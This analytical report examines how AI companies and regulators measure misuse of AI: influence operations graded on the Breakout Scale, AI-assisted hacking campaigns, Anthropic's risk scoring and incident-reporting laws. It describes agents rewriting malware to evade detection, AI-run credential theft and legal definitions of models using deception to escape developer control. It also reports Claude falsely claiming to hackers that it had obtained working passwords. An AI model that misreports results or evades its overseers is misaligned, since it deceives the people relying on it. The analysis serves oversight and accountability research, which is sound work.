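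Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive* called the story convenient for AI developers, who could present local opposition as the product of foreign disinformation. Within days the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made similar use of it, listing OpenAI's report among the sources alleging that China seeks to hobble the American AI industry (FDD, 2026). That allegation is much broader than OpenAI's finding, which concerned a contractor whose posts few people noticed.

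OpenAI itself did not blame China for the opposition to data centers. Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations, told reporters that the debate predated the campaign and that there was no sign the operators had influenced it, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). The same article cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed data centers in their communities.

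Researchers outside the company found little sign of a large foreign campaign. Graphika, a social media analysis company that had followed the opposition for a year, told WIRED that Americans were leading the online conversation (*China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*). It had found two possible exceptions: a network of AI-generated personas that occasionally mentioned US technology companies, and some Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that may have existed only to make money. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told Michigan Public that Chinese bots were posting little about the subject.

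These findings are compatible with OpenAI's, because a real campaign can be too small to notice from outside. The report is good evidence that a Chinese contractor tried to join the debate, but it is no evidence that China created the debate.

Even though the report is accurate, OpenAI's interests may have influenced its choice of subject. The company might not have reported an equally small campaign in favour of data centers. If it listed every operation it had banned, with the subject of each, readers could compare what it published with what it left out.

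### What the law requires

Legal reporting duties could reduce this problem, because the law rather than the company defines what must be reported. Three sets of rules apply to the largest models, or soon will.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

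- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the files needed to run it
- death or injury after the developer loses control of a model
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely

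The important term for misuse is catastrophic risk, which in the law covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

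A developer has 15 days from discovering a qualifying incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, the report to the Office needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that members of the public can report incidents too.

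The law exempts these reports from public records requests, but state officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The act is due to take effect in January 2027. The main difference for incident reports is the deadline, which will be 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. Developers will send their reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and that office will publish its own annual reports.

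The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these as events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
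- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death can therefore be enough. The European Commission has had the power to fine these developers since August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice specifies the Act's reporting deadlines. Developers that sign it promise a first report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta declined, but the Act still applies to it.

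| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Harm that triggers a report of misuse | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Similar to California | A single death, or other serious harm |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for signatories of the code |
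| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What becomes public | Annual anonymous summary from 2027 | Annual reports by the office | No duty to publish individual reports |

### Whether ordinary misuse would qualify

Cases already described can be used to test these thresholds roughly. No court has yet ruled on the legal text, so the results are interpretations of it.

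| Case | California, and New York from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Romance scam with hundreds of targets | No. People ran it, and losses were far below $1 billion | Unclear for lost savings; yes if it led to a victim's death |
| Theft of data by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Almost certainly not | Quite possibly, as a serious breach or a violation of data protection rights |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" propaganda | No | Very unlikely |
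| Blocked request about the chikungunya virus | No, because no harm followed | No, for the same reason |
| Failed rocket test in Yemen | No. The law's list of weapons leaves out conventional ones | No, unless the test hurt someone or caused serious damage |

California's reporting threshold applies to each incident separately, so fraud doesn't meet it even when total losses are very large. Ten thousand scams of $200,000 each would cause $2 billion in losses, but none would be reportable.

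Hacking comes closer to what the law makes developers report, which includes some cyberattacks and thefts carried out without meaningful human oversight. AI agents did nearly all the work in one of the ShinyHunters thefts. But Anthropic says people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data in the operations it describes, and lawyers could argue over whether that oversight was meaningful. To be reportable, an attack would also have to cause more than $1 billion in damage.

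Propaganda is the least likely to qualify under any of the three laws. It usually does harm by slightly changing what many people believe, and neither California's list nor the EU's includes that. In the EU, a campaign might count if it broke a law that protects fundamental rights, for example by inciting violence against a minority, but comments about electricity prices would not.

The EU threshold is low enough to cover some ordinary crime, but a company that bans a scammer may never learn that one of the scammer's targets later died by suicide. The code's deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so misuse that nobody connects to a model goes unreported, a gap that affects open-weight models most.

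California also requires developers to report an incident only after they discover it, and most of the misuse they discover is far too small to require a report. The state's first annual summary could accurately list no catastrophic misuse for 2026, even though criminals used Claude that year to steal millions of payment card records.

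## Influence operations: grading how far a campaign spread

Reporting laws don't cover most propaganda, so the public depends on developers to say how much effect an AI-assisted campaign had. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020, before he became OpenAI's principal investigator. This means OpenAI grades its own cases by its investigator's method. Outsiders can still check many of the grades because the scale is public and relies on posts and articles they can look up.

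### The six categories

Researchers who discover an influence operation rarely know what its operators hoped to achieve, so they can't tell whether it succeeded. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), proposed measuring how far the content travelled instead. The lower grades depend on whether the content left the community where it started and whether it left the platform where it started. The upper grades depend on who repeated it and what happened as a result.

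| Category | How far the operation got |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat the content |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

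Suppose someone posts a forged photo of a burning power station in a Facebook group for one party's supporters. The operation is in Category 1 while the photo stays in that group. It reaches Category 2 if the same supporters also share the photo on Telegram, and Category 3 if football fans and parents' groups on both platforms start sharing it. The grade rises to 4 if a newspaper prints the photo, to 5 if a candidate shares it, and to 6 if a minister closes the station because of it.

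One careless editor can therefore move a campaign from Category 1 to Category 4 in a day. Nimmo wanted journalists, politicians and celebrities to understand this, because operators may target them.

Category 6, the top grade, mixes an operation's effects with its content. An operation can reach it by prompting a policy response or by calling for violence, even if nobody acts on the call. The grades are also only ranks, and the step from 1 to 2 needn't equal the step from 4 to 5, so an average grade for a year's cases would mean little.

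EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, compared six frameworks and found that only Nimmo's Breakout Scale and EU DisinfoLab's own index give clear instructions for measuring impact. It also noted that Nimmo's scale reflects his scepticism about view and share counts. One of Anthropic's September 2026 cases shows how views can be faked. A Turkish company used Claude to build an election-manipulation service for Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts and a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. According to Anthropic, one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

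### A data center campaign and a fake think tank

OpenAI's June 2026 report states only one grade, a Category 1 for "Tech and Tariffs", whose posts stayed on one platform. But CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had rated the report's two campaigns 1 and 2, which would put "Data Center Bandwagon" in Category 2. That fits the definitions, because OpenAI described the data center group as posting on several platforms but found no meaningful spread beyond its own activity.

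The International Burke Institute, a fake think tank that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, got a slightly higher grade, at the lower end of Category 3. Its operators promoted it on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, so the content had clearly spread beyond its first platform. The evidence that it had spread beyond its first community was weaker. Typical posts got few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

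Follower counts can also mislead. One X account in an operation OpenAI called "Vague Focus" had 17,000 followers. The account was created in 2014 under another name, posted for three days and then went silent until 2024. OpenAI considered this typical of accounts taken over from their original owners. It placed the public side of the operation at the low end of Category 2.

Large view counts alone don't establish how far a campaign spread. When OpenAI reviewed the "Stop News" operation again in 2025, its YouTube channel listed about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them. OpenAI had originally graded the operation Category 3 in October 2024, largely because of its apparent partnerships with other organizations.

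In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI thought the institution mattered more than the audience it had reached so far. The website claimed to have famous experts such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled were copies of work published elsewhere. Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author, who hadn't known the site was using her name, and found other listed experts who had died before the institute existed. The institute insists it is a legitimate think tank. If OpenAI is right, the operators had built something they could use for years, but the Breakout Scale doesn't measure that until the content spreads.

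### "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines"

In October 2026, OpenAI placed a Russian operation it named "Dark Clark" in Category 5. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that it was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, also reported the Category 5 grade and said few of OpenAI's cases rise above Category 1 or 2.

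The operators ran a supposed research platform in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. The center employed local people who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but it also meddled in politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

The Category 5 grade rests on a hoax about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators wrote in internal reports that they had posed as an education authority in Lima in May 2026 and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Bandera. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school did so. A Polish outlet then covered the event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people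 who profess support for Bandera. This public response made the operation the widest-reaching OpenAI had found, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

Press reports confirm the school event and the politician's reaction. The claim that these operators sent the email comes from the operators themselves, who also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI accepted this claim, though it warned against taking the operators' reports at face value.

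Other fakes got attention too. The operators circulated an audio clip in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia, they released another in which a supposed water company employee warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this. Johnson treats fact-checks and denials as signs that a story has grown too big for officials to ignore. They prove that officials noticed, but a government may also deny a rumour early to stop it from growing.

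A stricter reader of the scale could argue for Category 6. If a school held an event because of a forged email, the operation caused a concrete action. OpenAI's lower grade seems more sensible for one school event, but the definitions don't require it. Category 6 has no minimum size, so a school event and a new national law could both qualify.

OpenAI graded the Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", Category 4 for its articles and Category 2 for its social media comments. Its operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to editors. One of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", was presented as an American freelancer, but Instagram's information placed his account in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names, in about a dozen outlets.

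One of those outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Few of those followers may have read the articles, which often drew little reaction. The placements also took very different amounts of work. Four of the fake authors together published at least 21 articles in the Middle East Monitor, a British publication, according to a count cited by NPR. Another posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where anyone who signs up can publish without prior review by staff. Getting an article past an editor is a much better sign of success than posting on an open page, even when that page is on a news site.

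### What a high grade says about AI

The "Dark Clark" operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign content, though it did help with some forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings. The Social Research Center's unwitting employees seem to have produced most of its published material.

OpenAI's highest grade went to an operation that might have spread just as far without AI. OpenAI thought both October operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before the AI age, with AI making some of the work easier. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut and that this helped get them caught. The hoax in Lima could still have reached the European Parliament without ChatGPT, but OpenAI would then have had no case to grade.

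The highest grade Anthropic gave in September 2026 was Category 4, for an operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic linked the person running it to Politology, a successor to the propaganda arm of the Russian mercenary group Wagner. OpenAI did not formally attribute "Dark Clark" to anyone, but it also reported evidence of connections to Politology. If one experienced organization was behind both operations, its staff and contacts may explain the grades better than its use of chatbots does.

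AI probably contributed more to the Iranian operation, despite its lower grade. Linvill thought it helped the operators write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier. The operators in "Bogus Bylines" relied on editors for distribution, and good English and a convincing pitch helped to persuade those editors. This complicates an older view of what AI can do for propagandists. In May 2024, OpenAI found that its services had not given the influence operations it had exposed a meaningfully larger audience. Nimmo said at the time that AI could generate content but couldn't solve the harder problem of distribution (Michigan Public, 2024).

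To measure the harm from AI, a researcher would need to compare how far an operation spread with how far it would have spread without AI. The Breakout Scale measures only how far it spread. So the rise in OpenAI's grades from mostly 1s and 2s to a 4 and a 5 is weak evidence that AI is making propaganda more effective, especially since two operations account for the rise.

OpenAI also found that, among the 30 covert operations it had exposed in two and a half years, those that got content into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. If reach is measured on the Breakout Scale, this is partly true by definition, because an operation needs mainstream coverage to enter Category 4. The finding is still a good reason to warn editors about unsolicited articles from freelancers they have never met.

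### Anthropic's nine cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence cases and grades eight of them on the same scale.

| Operation | Grade | Evidence of spread |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | 4 | Daily FM broadcasts; local news outlets carried the material |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | 3 | Channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards shared it on several platforms |
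| Fake news in favour of Bangladesh's Awami League | 3 | Matching videos on several channels and platforms |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | 3 | Activity on several platforms |
| Fake local news sites run by a French advertising agency | 2 | None beyond the agency's own sites and accounts |
| Election-manipulation service for Malaysia | 2 | Several platforms, but no sign that real communities took it up |
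| Iranian exile opposition movement (MEK) | 2 | The movement's own media and supporting accounts |
| Political posts in Kenya | 1 | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | None | Publication and broadcast through state outlets |

Anthropic relies on public sources, news reports and data from other companies to judge an operation's effect once the content is live. It found that most of the content drew little or no real engagement, and in several cases it banned the accounts before the operation could build an audience.

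A low grade can therefore mean that an operation was weak or that a developer stopped it early. The French agency had about 70 fake news sites, more than 250 commenting accounts on X and at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic believes it caught the network before it could attract real readers. Nobody knows what grade the network would have received after another year of operating, so its Category 2 grade doesn't measure how much harm the ban prevented.

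Anthropic seems to have applied the definitions inconsistently. It put the Malaysian service in Category 2 because no real communities had taken up the content. But it put two other campaigns in Category 3, the UAE one because it ran on several platforms, and the Bangladeshi one despite finding no audience beyond the channels that carried the videos. Both might belong in Category 2 under Nimmo's definitions. If one company's grades can be off by a category, a one-category difference between years or between companies means very little.

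The scale also fits broadcasting poorly. The Central African station and the MEK both had radio, and the MEK also had television, but only the station's operation reached Category 4. This is most likely because other news outlets carried the station's material, while the MEK's content stayed on its own channels.

The Russian state media case is the only one in Anthropic's report without a Breakout Scale grade. People connected to outlets such as Sputnik and RT used Claude to write articles, headlines and broadcast captions, and Anthropic confirmed that at least some of this went on air. The scale tracks whether content spreads beyond where it started, but an item on RT starts with a worldwide audience. Anthropic found that the widest real reach came through state media, so the grades leave out some of the largest audiences in the report.

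### Reach and persuasion

Even a perfect measure of reach would leave out whether anyone changed their mind. In simple terms:

people persuaded = people reached × share of them persuaded

A viral post that reaches a million people and persuades one in 10,000 changes 100 minds. An operator who holds private conversations with 500 people and persuades one in five also changes 100 minds, but would get a much lower grade.

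EU DisinfoLab distinguishes a campaign's "potential" impact from its "effective" impact. Researchers infer potential impact from signs such as views and spread across platforms. Effective impact means changes in attitudes or actions, and measuring it often requires studies with human subjects. All six frameworks that EU DisinfoLab reviewed involve some speculation, because it is hard to prove that a campaign caused a change.

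*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, takes the objection further. It accepts the Breakout Scale for operations that try to go viral but argues that the scale fails for those that don't need a wide audience. It draws on an April 2025 case in which Anthropic found a company using Claude to run fake social media personas for clients. Anthropic concluded that investigators needed new ways to evaluate operations that build relationships and become part of a community. The paper proposes a framework that also covers people's individual conversations with AI and the information inside the models themselves.

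The MEK operation illustrates what such a framework would have to capture. Its operators had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know AI was involved. They also collected material from more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran, sorting them by details such as their arrest history. This could badly hurt a few dozen people without a single post going viral, and the operation's Category 2 grade doesn't reflect that risk.

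Other operations target an even smaller audience. The UAE campaign wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, where the listeners who mattered were diplomats. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached them. The people behind "Data Center Bandwagon" also tried to harass the Chinese dissident Li Ying. Harassment can succeed without reaching anyone else if it silences its target.

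Nimmo defends the scale on practical grounds. Investigators need to compare operations as they find them, using evidence that others can verify. They can see public posts as soon as operators publish them, but not private conversations. A framework based on chat records would work mainly for the companies that hold those records, and outsiders would have to trust the results. That is a serious problem because the companies already choose which cases to publish.

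A low grade on the scale is good evidence that a campaign aimed at the general public had little effect, because posts can't persuade people they never reach. A high grade is weaker evidence of harm, because an audience may see a story and reject it.

A low grade shows almost nothing about an operation aimed at a few people, and developers could make this clear by naming the intended audience next to the grade. OpenAI came close to doing this for the operation "Vague Focus" when it graded only the public posts and stated that it had too little evidence to assess the covert attempts to manipulate individuals.

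## Cyber operations: scoring banned accounts and checking them against breaches

Hacking should be easier to measure than propaganda, because victims of a successful attack can discover that files were stolen or systems damaged. But Anthropic's most detailed study of AI-assisted hackers, a June 2026 analysis of 832 banned accounts, shows what offenders asked Claude to do and doesn't count break-ins. Researchers need other records to learn what happened to victims, and the people who keep those records often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

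### What the hackers used Claude for

Guru and colleagues summarized each account's activity and matched the summary to ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking methods kept by the non-profit MITRE. The catalogue lists attackers' goals, called tactics, such as hiding from security software, and the ways to reach them, called techniques. The 832 accounts produced 13,873 observations, or about 17 each, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

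| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a breached network | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help preparing an attack. Of the 574 who used Claude to develop capabilities, 560 were working on malware. Only 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a network they had broken into.

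These figures cover only requests to Claude, so they can miss parts of an attack. A hacker who wrote malware with Claude and then moved through the victim's network by hand, or with another company's model, would count only as a malware developer. Anthropic included only accounts it knew enough about to identify techniques, so someone who asked only one suspicious question probably isn't in the sample. Of the accounts included, 80% used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which may be one reason writing software appears so often.

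### A score for how worrying an account is

Guru and colleagues gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100. The score has three parts: how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact.

Security specialists usually calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, so if any factor is zero, the risk is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks something essential will fail. ARiES adds its parts instead, because Anthropic wanted to know which accounts deserve attention even when one part is missing or unclear.

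One of Anthropic's examples is a novice who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working tool that could spread between computers. Suppose, with invented numbers and equal weights, that each part runs from 0 to 1, and the novice scores 0 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.8 for potential impact:

multiplied: 0 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0

added: 0 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 out of 3

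Multiplying the scores would hide the case from investigators, while adding them puts it fairly high on their list. The same applies to a criminal who has built working malware but has no known victim.

This makes ARiES useful for deciding whom to investigate but poor as a measure of harm. Someone who robbed a hospital and someone who never attacked anyone can both score high. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. The average score could therefore rise in a year when hackers harmed fewer people.

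Security analysts often judge attackers by their technical skill, which was only weakly related to the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score and compared it with what remained. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used was an equally weak guide.

Using Claude to move through a breached network was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. But this may be partly circular, because Anthropic's scoring gives such activity a high risk weight.

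The account behind a spying campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did, so counting techniques alone would not have identified it as the most serious offender in the study. It stood out because an AI agent linked the techniques together and carried out much of the attack, which ATT&CK has no entry for.

### Testing the rise in risky accounts

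The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues think this suggests that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but they also write that "improved threat detection techniques may have contributed to this increase".

A change in which accounts entered the sample could explain the entire rise. Suppose that offenders behaved the same way all year, but that low-risk accounts became about 39% as likely to enter the sample as before, relative to riskier ones. For every 1,000 accounts in the first half of the study, the second half would have:

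riskier accounts = 335

low-risk accounts = 665 × 0.394 ≈ 262

share rated medium risk or higher = 335 ÷ (335 + 262) ≈ 56.1%

The result would be the same if Anthropic became two and a half times as likely to catch and document riskier offenders, with no change for the others.

That would be a big change in six months, but it could happen. If filters began to stop simple malware requests sooner, for example, investigators would have less material on the people making them and would leave more of those people out. Even a smaller change, with low-risk accounts becoming 70% as likely to enter, would raise the riskier share to about 42%, accounting for more than a third of the reported rise. If Anthropic got better at documenting minor offenders, selection could also hide part of a real increase.

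Scores might also rise because investigators learned more about each account. An offender who seems to be practising on test machines will look more dangerous once a tip from another company reveals a victim.

Guru and colleagues support their interpretation with a change in what people asked for. Requests for help with listing the user accounts on a system rose by 8.9%, and those for automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while those for capability development fell by 12%. Hackers mostly do the first two after breaking in. This fits a real shift towards live attacks, but the same change would appear if riskier accounts made up more of the sample, because the techniques their users prefer would become more common.

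The study also concludes that the number of hackers using AI is growing. This may well be true, but a sample of accounts chosen for their detail can't show it. Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how many hacking accounts it investigated in each half-year and how many it left out. Better still, it could score a random sample of the accounts it banned in each period, using the same kinds of evidence for each.

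### Three campaigns and their victims

Case studies can show completed harm, which the scores cannot. Anthropic labels each group it tracks with "GTG" (Generative Threat Group) and a number.

The best-known case is GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic believed to be working for the Chinese state. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the group had used Claude against about 30 organizations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Guru and colleagues write that the victims included government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

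Security researchers criticized the evidence. Anthropic's report named no victims and included no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organizations can search for in their own networks. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* called the disclosure important and the attack much more sophisticated than the AI-assisted malware Google had recently described, but said the use of AI only bordered on agentic.

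Anthropic also reported that Claude had sometimes told the hackers it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work. An investigator who reads such a conversation can't assume that every success Claude claims in it is real.

Tentler's general doubt is harder to sustain now that other investigators have found AI agents in attacks. But the estimate of 80 to 90% still depends on conversation records that only Anthropic has. Anthropic's September 2026 report included indicators of compromise for several of the hacking groups. These help outsiders confirm that an attack took place, but not how much of it AI carried out.

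That report describes GTG-20006, a spying operation whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. It concentrated on Ukraine and on makers of military drones. The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two manufacturers of drone components and stole all the development software for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

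The main uplift Anthropic claims in this case is speed. When security software recognized the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it escaped detection again. Anthropic concludes that attackers can now, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can respond. It doesn't report how often the agents rewrote the malware or how many more victims the group reached as a result. Microsoft had described in July 2026 how the group attacked hotel guests, which is outside evidence for part of the campaign.

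GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who stole the payment card records mentioned earlier. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work, copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. In another case, the hackers went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

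Anthropic's wording separates several degrees of harm in this case. The hackers "exfiltrated", or copied out, data from the technology provider. At an airline, they "accessed" systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, which doesn't establish that they took them all. At an energy company, they "claimed" they could control the electric car chargers in customers' homes. A count of stolen records should include only the data from the technology provider.

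| Campaign | Completed harm | Claimed uplift | Evidence from outside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Break-ins at a small number of about 30 targets | AI did 80–90% of the work | Little that outsiders could check at first |
| GTG-20006 | Stolen mailboxes, drone software and over 300,000 identity records | Malware rebuilt automatically after detection | Microsoft described part of the campaign |
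| GTG-50014 | Over a terabyte from one victim; data from about 200 customers of another | Thefts in hours, with agents doing most of the work | The thieves put one victim's data on a public website |

The three cases are good evidence of harm by people who used AI, but weaker evidence of how much harm AI added, because none has a measured baseline for uplift. Readers can't judge whether thirty-four hours is fast without knowing how long a practised gang with ordinary software takes to do the same job. Anthropic acknowledges that criminals were stealing and reselling data on a large scale before they had AI agents.

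Readers can also mistake counts of targets for counts of victims. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organizations, but Anthropic's figure includes organizations that appeared only in the group's planning and scouting.

The difference is larger in other cases. GTG-10007, a group in China that included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organizations, and Anthropic describes break-ins or data theft at three of them. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to it. GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist, had more success against fewer targets and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

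### Google's view from both sides

Google's reports add evidence from Mandiant's investigations of break-ins. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported that hackers had become more productive in late 2025, when they used AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware. In May, it reported an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, the first such exploit it believed criminals had built with AI.

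The September edition contained a case with evidence from the victim's side. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a criminal broke into an organization's cloud systems and set up a team of AI agents there. In under six hours, the agents scanned other systems and collected thousands of login credentials, fixing technical problems without help. This is stronger evidence than a conversation log alone because Mandiant traced the campaign from a real break-in, but it doesn't show what the criminal did with the credentials.

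Google said in that edition that it had not seen hackers use fully autonomous attack systems against real targets. Ten weeks later it declared that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Its investigators had found an exposed server with an AI system that worked out which flaws software updates fixed, then attacked computers that didn't have the updates yet. The server also held data stolen from victims. Matthews (2026) noted in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organizations the system had successfully attacked.

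The September edition covered activity from April to June, so the evidence behind the two statements is more than ten weeks apart, and the change may have been less sudden than it looks. Both statements also depend on what counts as autonomous. In the six-hour theft, a person carried out the first break-in and agents did much of the rest. Analysts could disagree about whether that was an autonomous attack or a human attack with good tools. Without a fixed definition, the number of attacks counted as autonomous can rise because analysts use the word more readily.

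John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told reporters that most attackers still exploit known security flaws that haven't been fixed, but much faster and on a larger scale. If he is right, more victims should appear in records of ordinary breaches, whether or not anyone connects those breaches with AI.

### Breach records kept by others

The *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the telecommunications company Verizon, counts a breach when someone confirms that data reached an unauthorized person. Such a breach is much closer to harm than a banned account is.

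The two kinds of record overlap only in part, because Verizon's study leaves out criminals who wrote malware with Claude but never used it, and Anthropic's leaves out thieves who used an open-weight model. One offender can also cause many breaches, as in the theft from 200 customers of a single software provider, so the number of breaches can double without twice as many hackers.

Verizon's 2026 edition isn't an independent check on Anthropic's findings about AI, because it includes some of them. Guru and colleagues gave Verizon 11 of the 12 months of data in their own report. If the two publications agree about how hackers use AI, that may only be because they used the same accounts. Verizon's breach records from other contributors could provide an independent check if someone matched them to banned accounts by victim and date.

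*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets AI agents run hacking tools. Security teams originally built such software to test their own defences. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reported that some of the attacks had caused downtime and others had given the attackers a foothold inside a network.

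The NCSC did not quantify the rise. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency found that attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This matches Hultquist's description, and the NCSC and Google both named the tools PentAGI and Cairn.

These frameworks are currently noisy and therefore easy to detect. Defenders probably detect a larger share of attacks that use them than of attacks by careful human intruders, so reports may exaggerate their part in hacking as a whole. The NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier, in which case reported attacks could fall while actual attacks rise.

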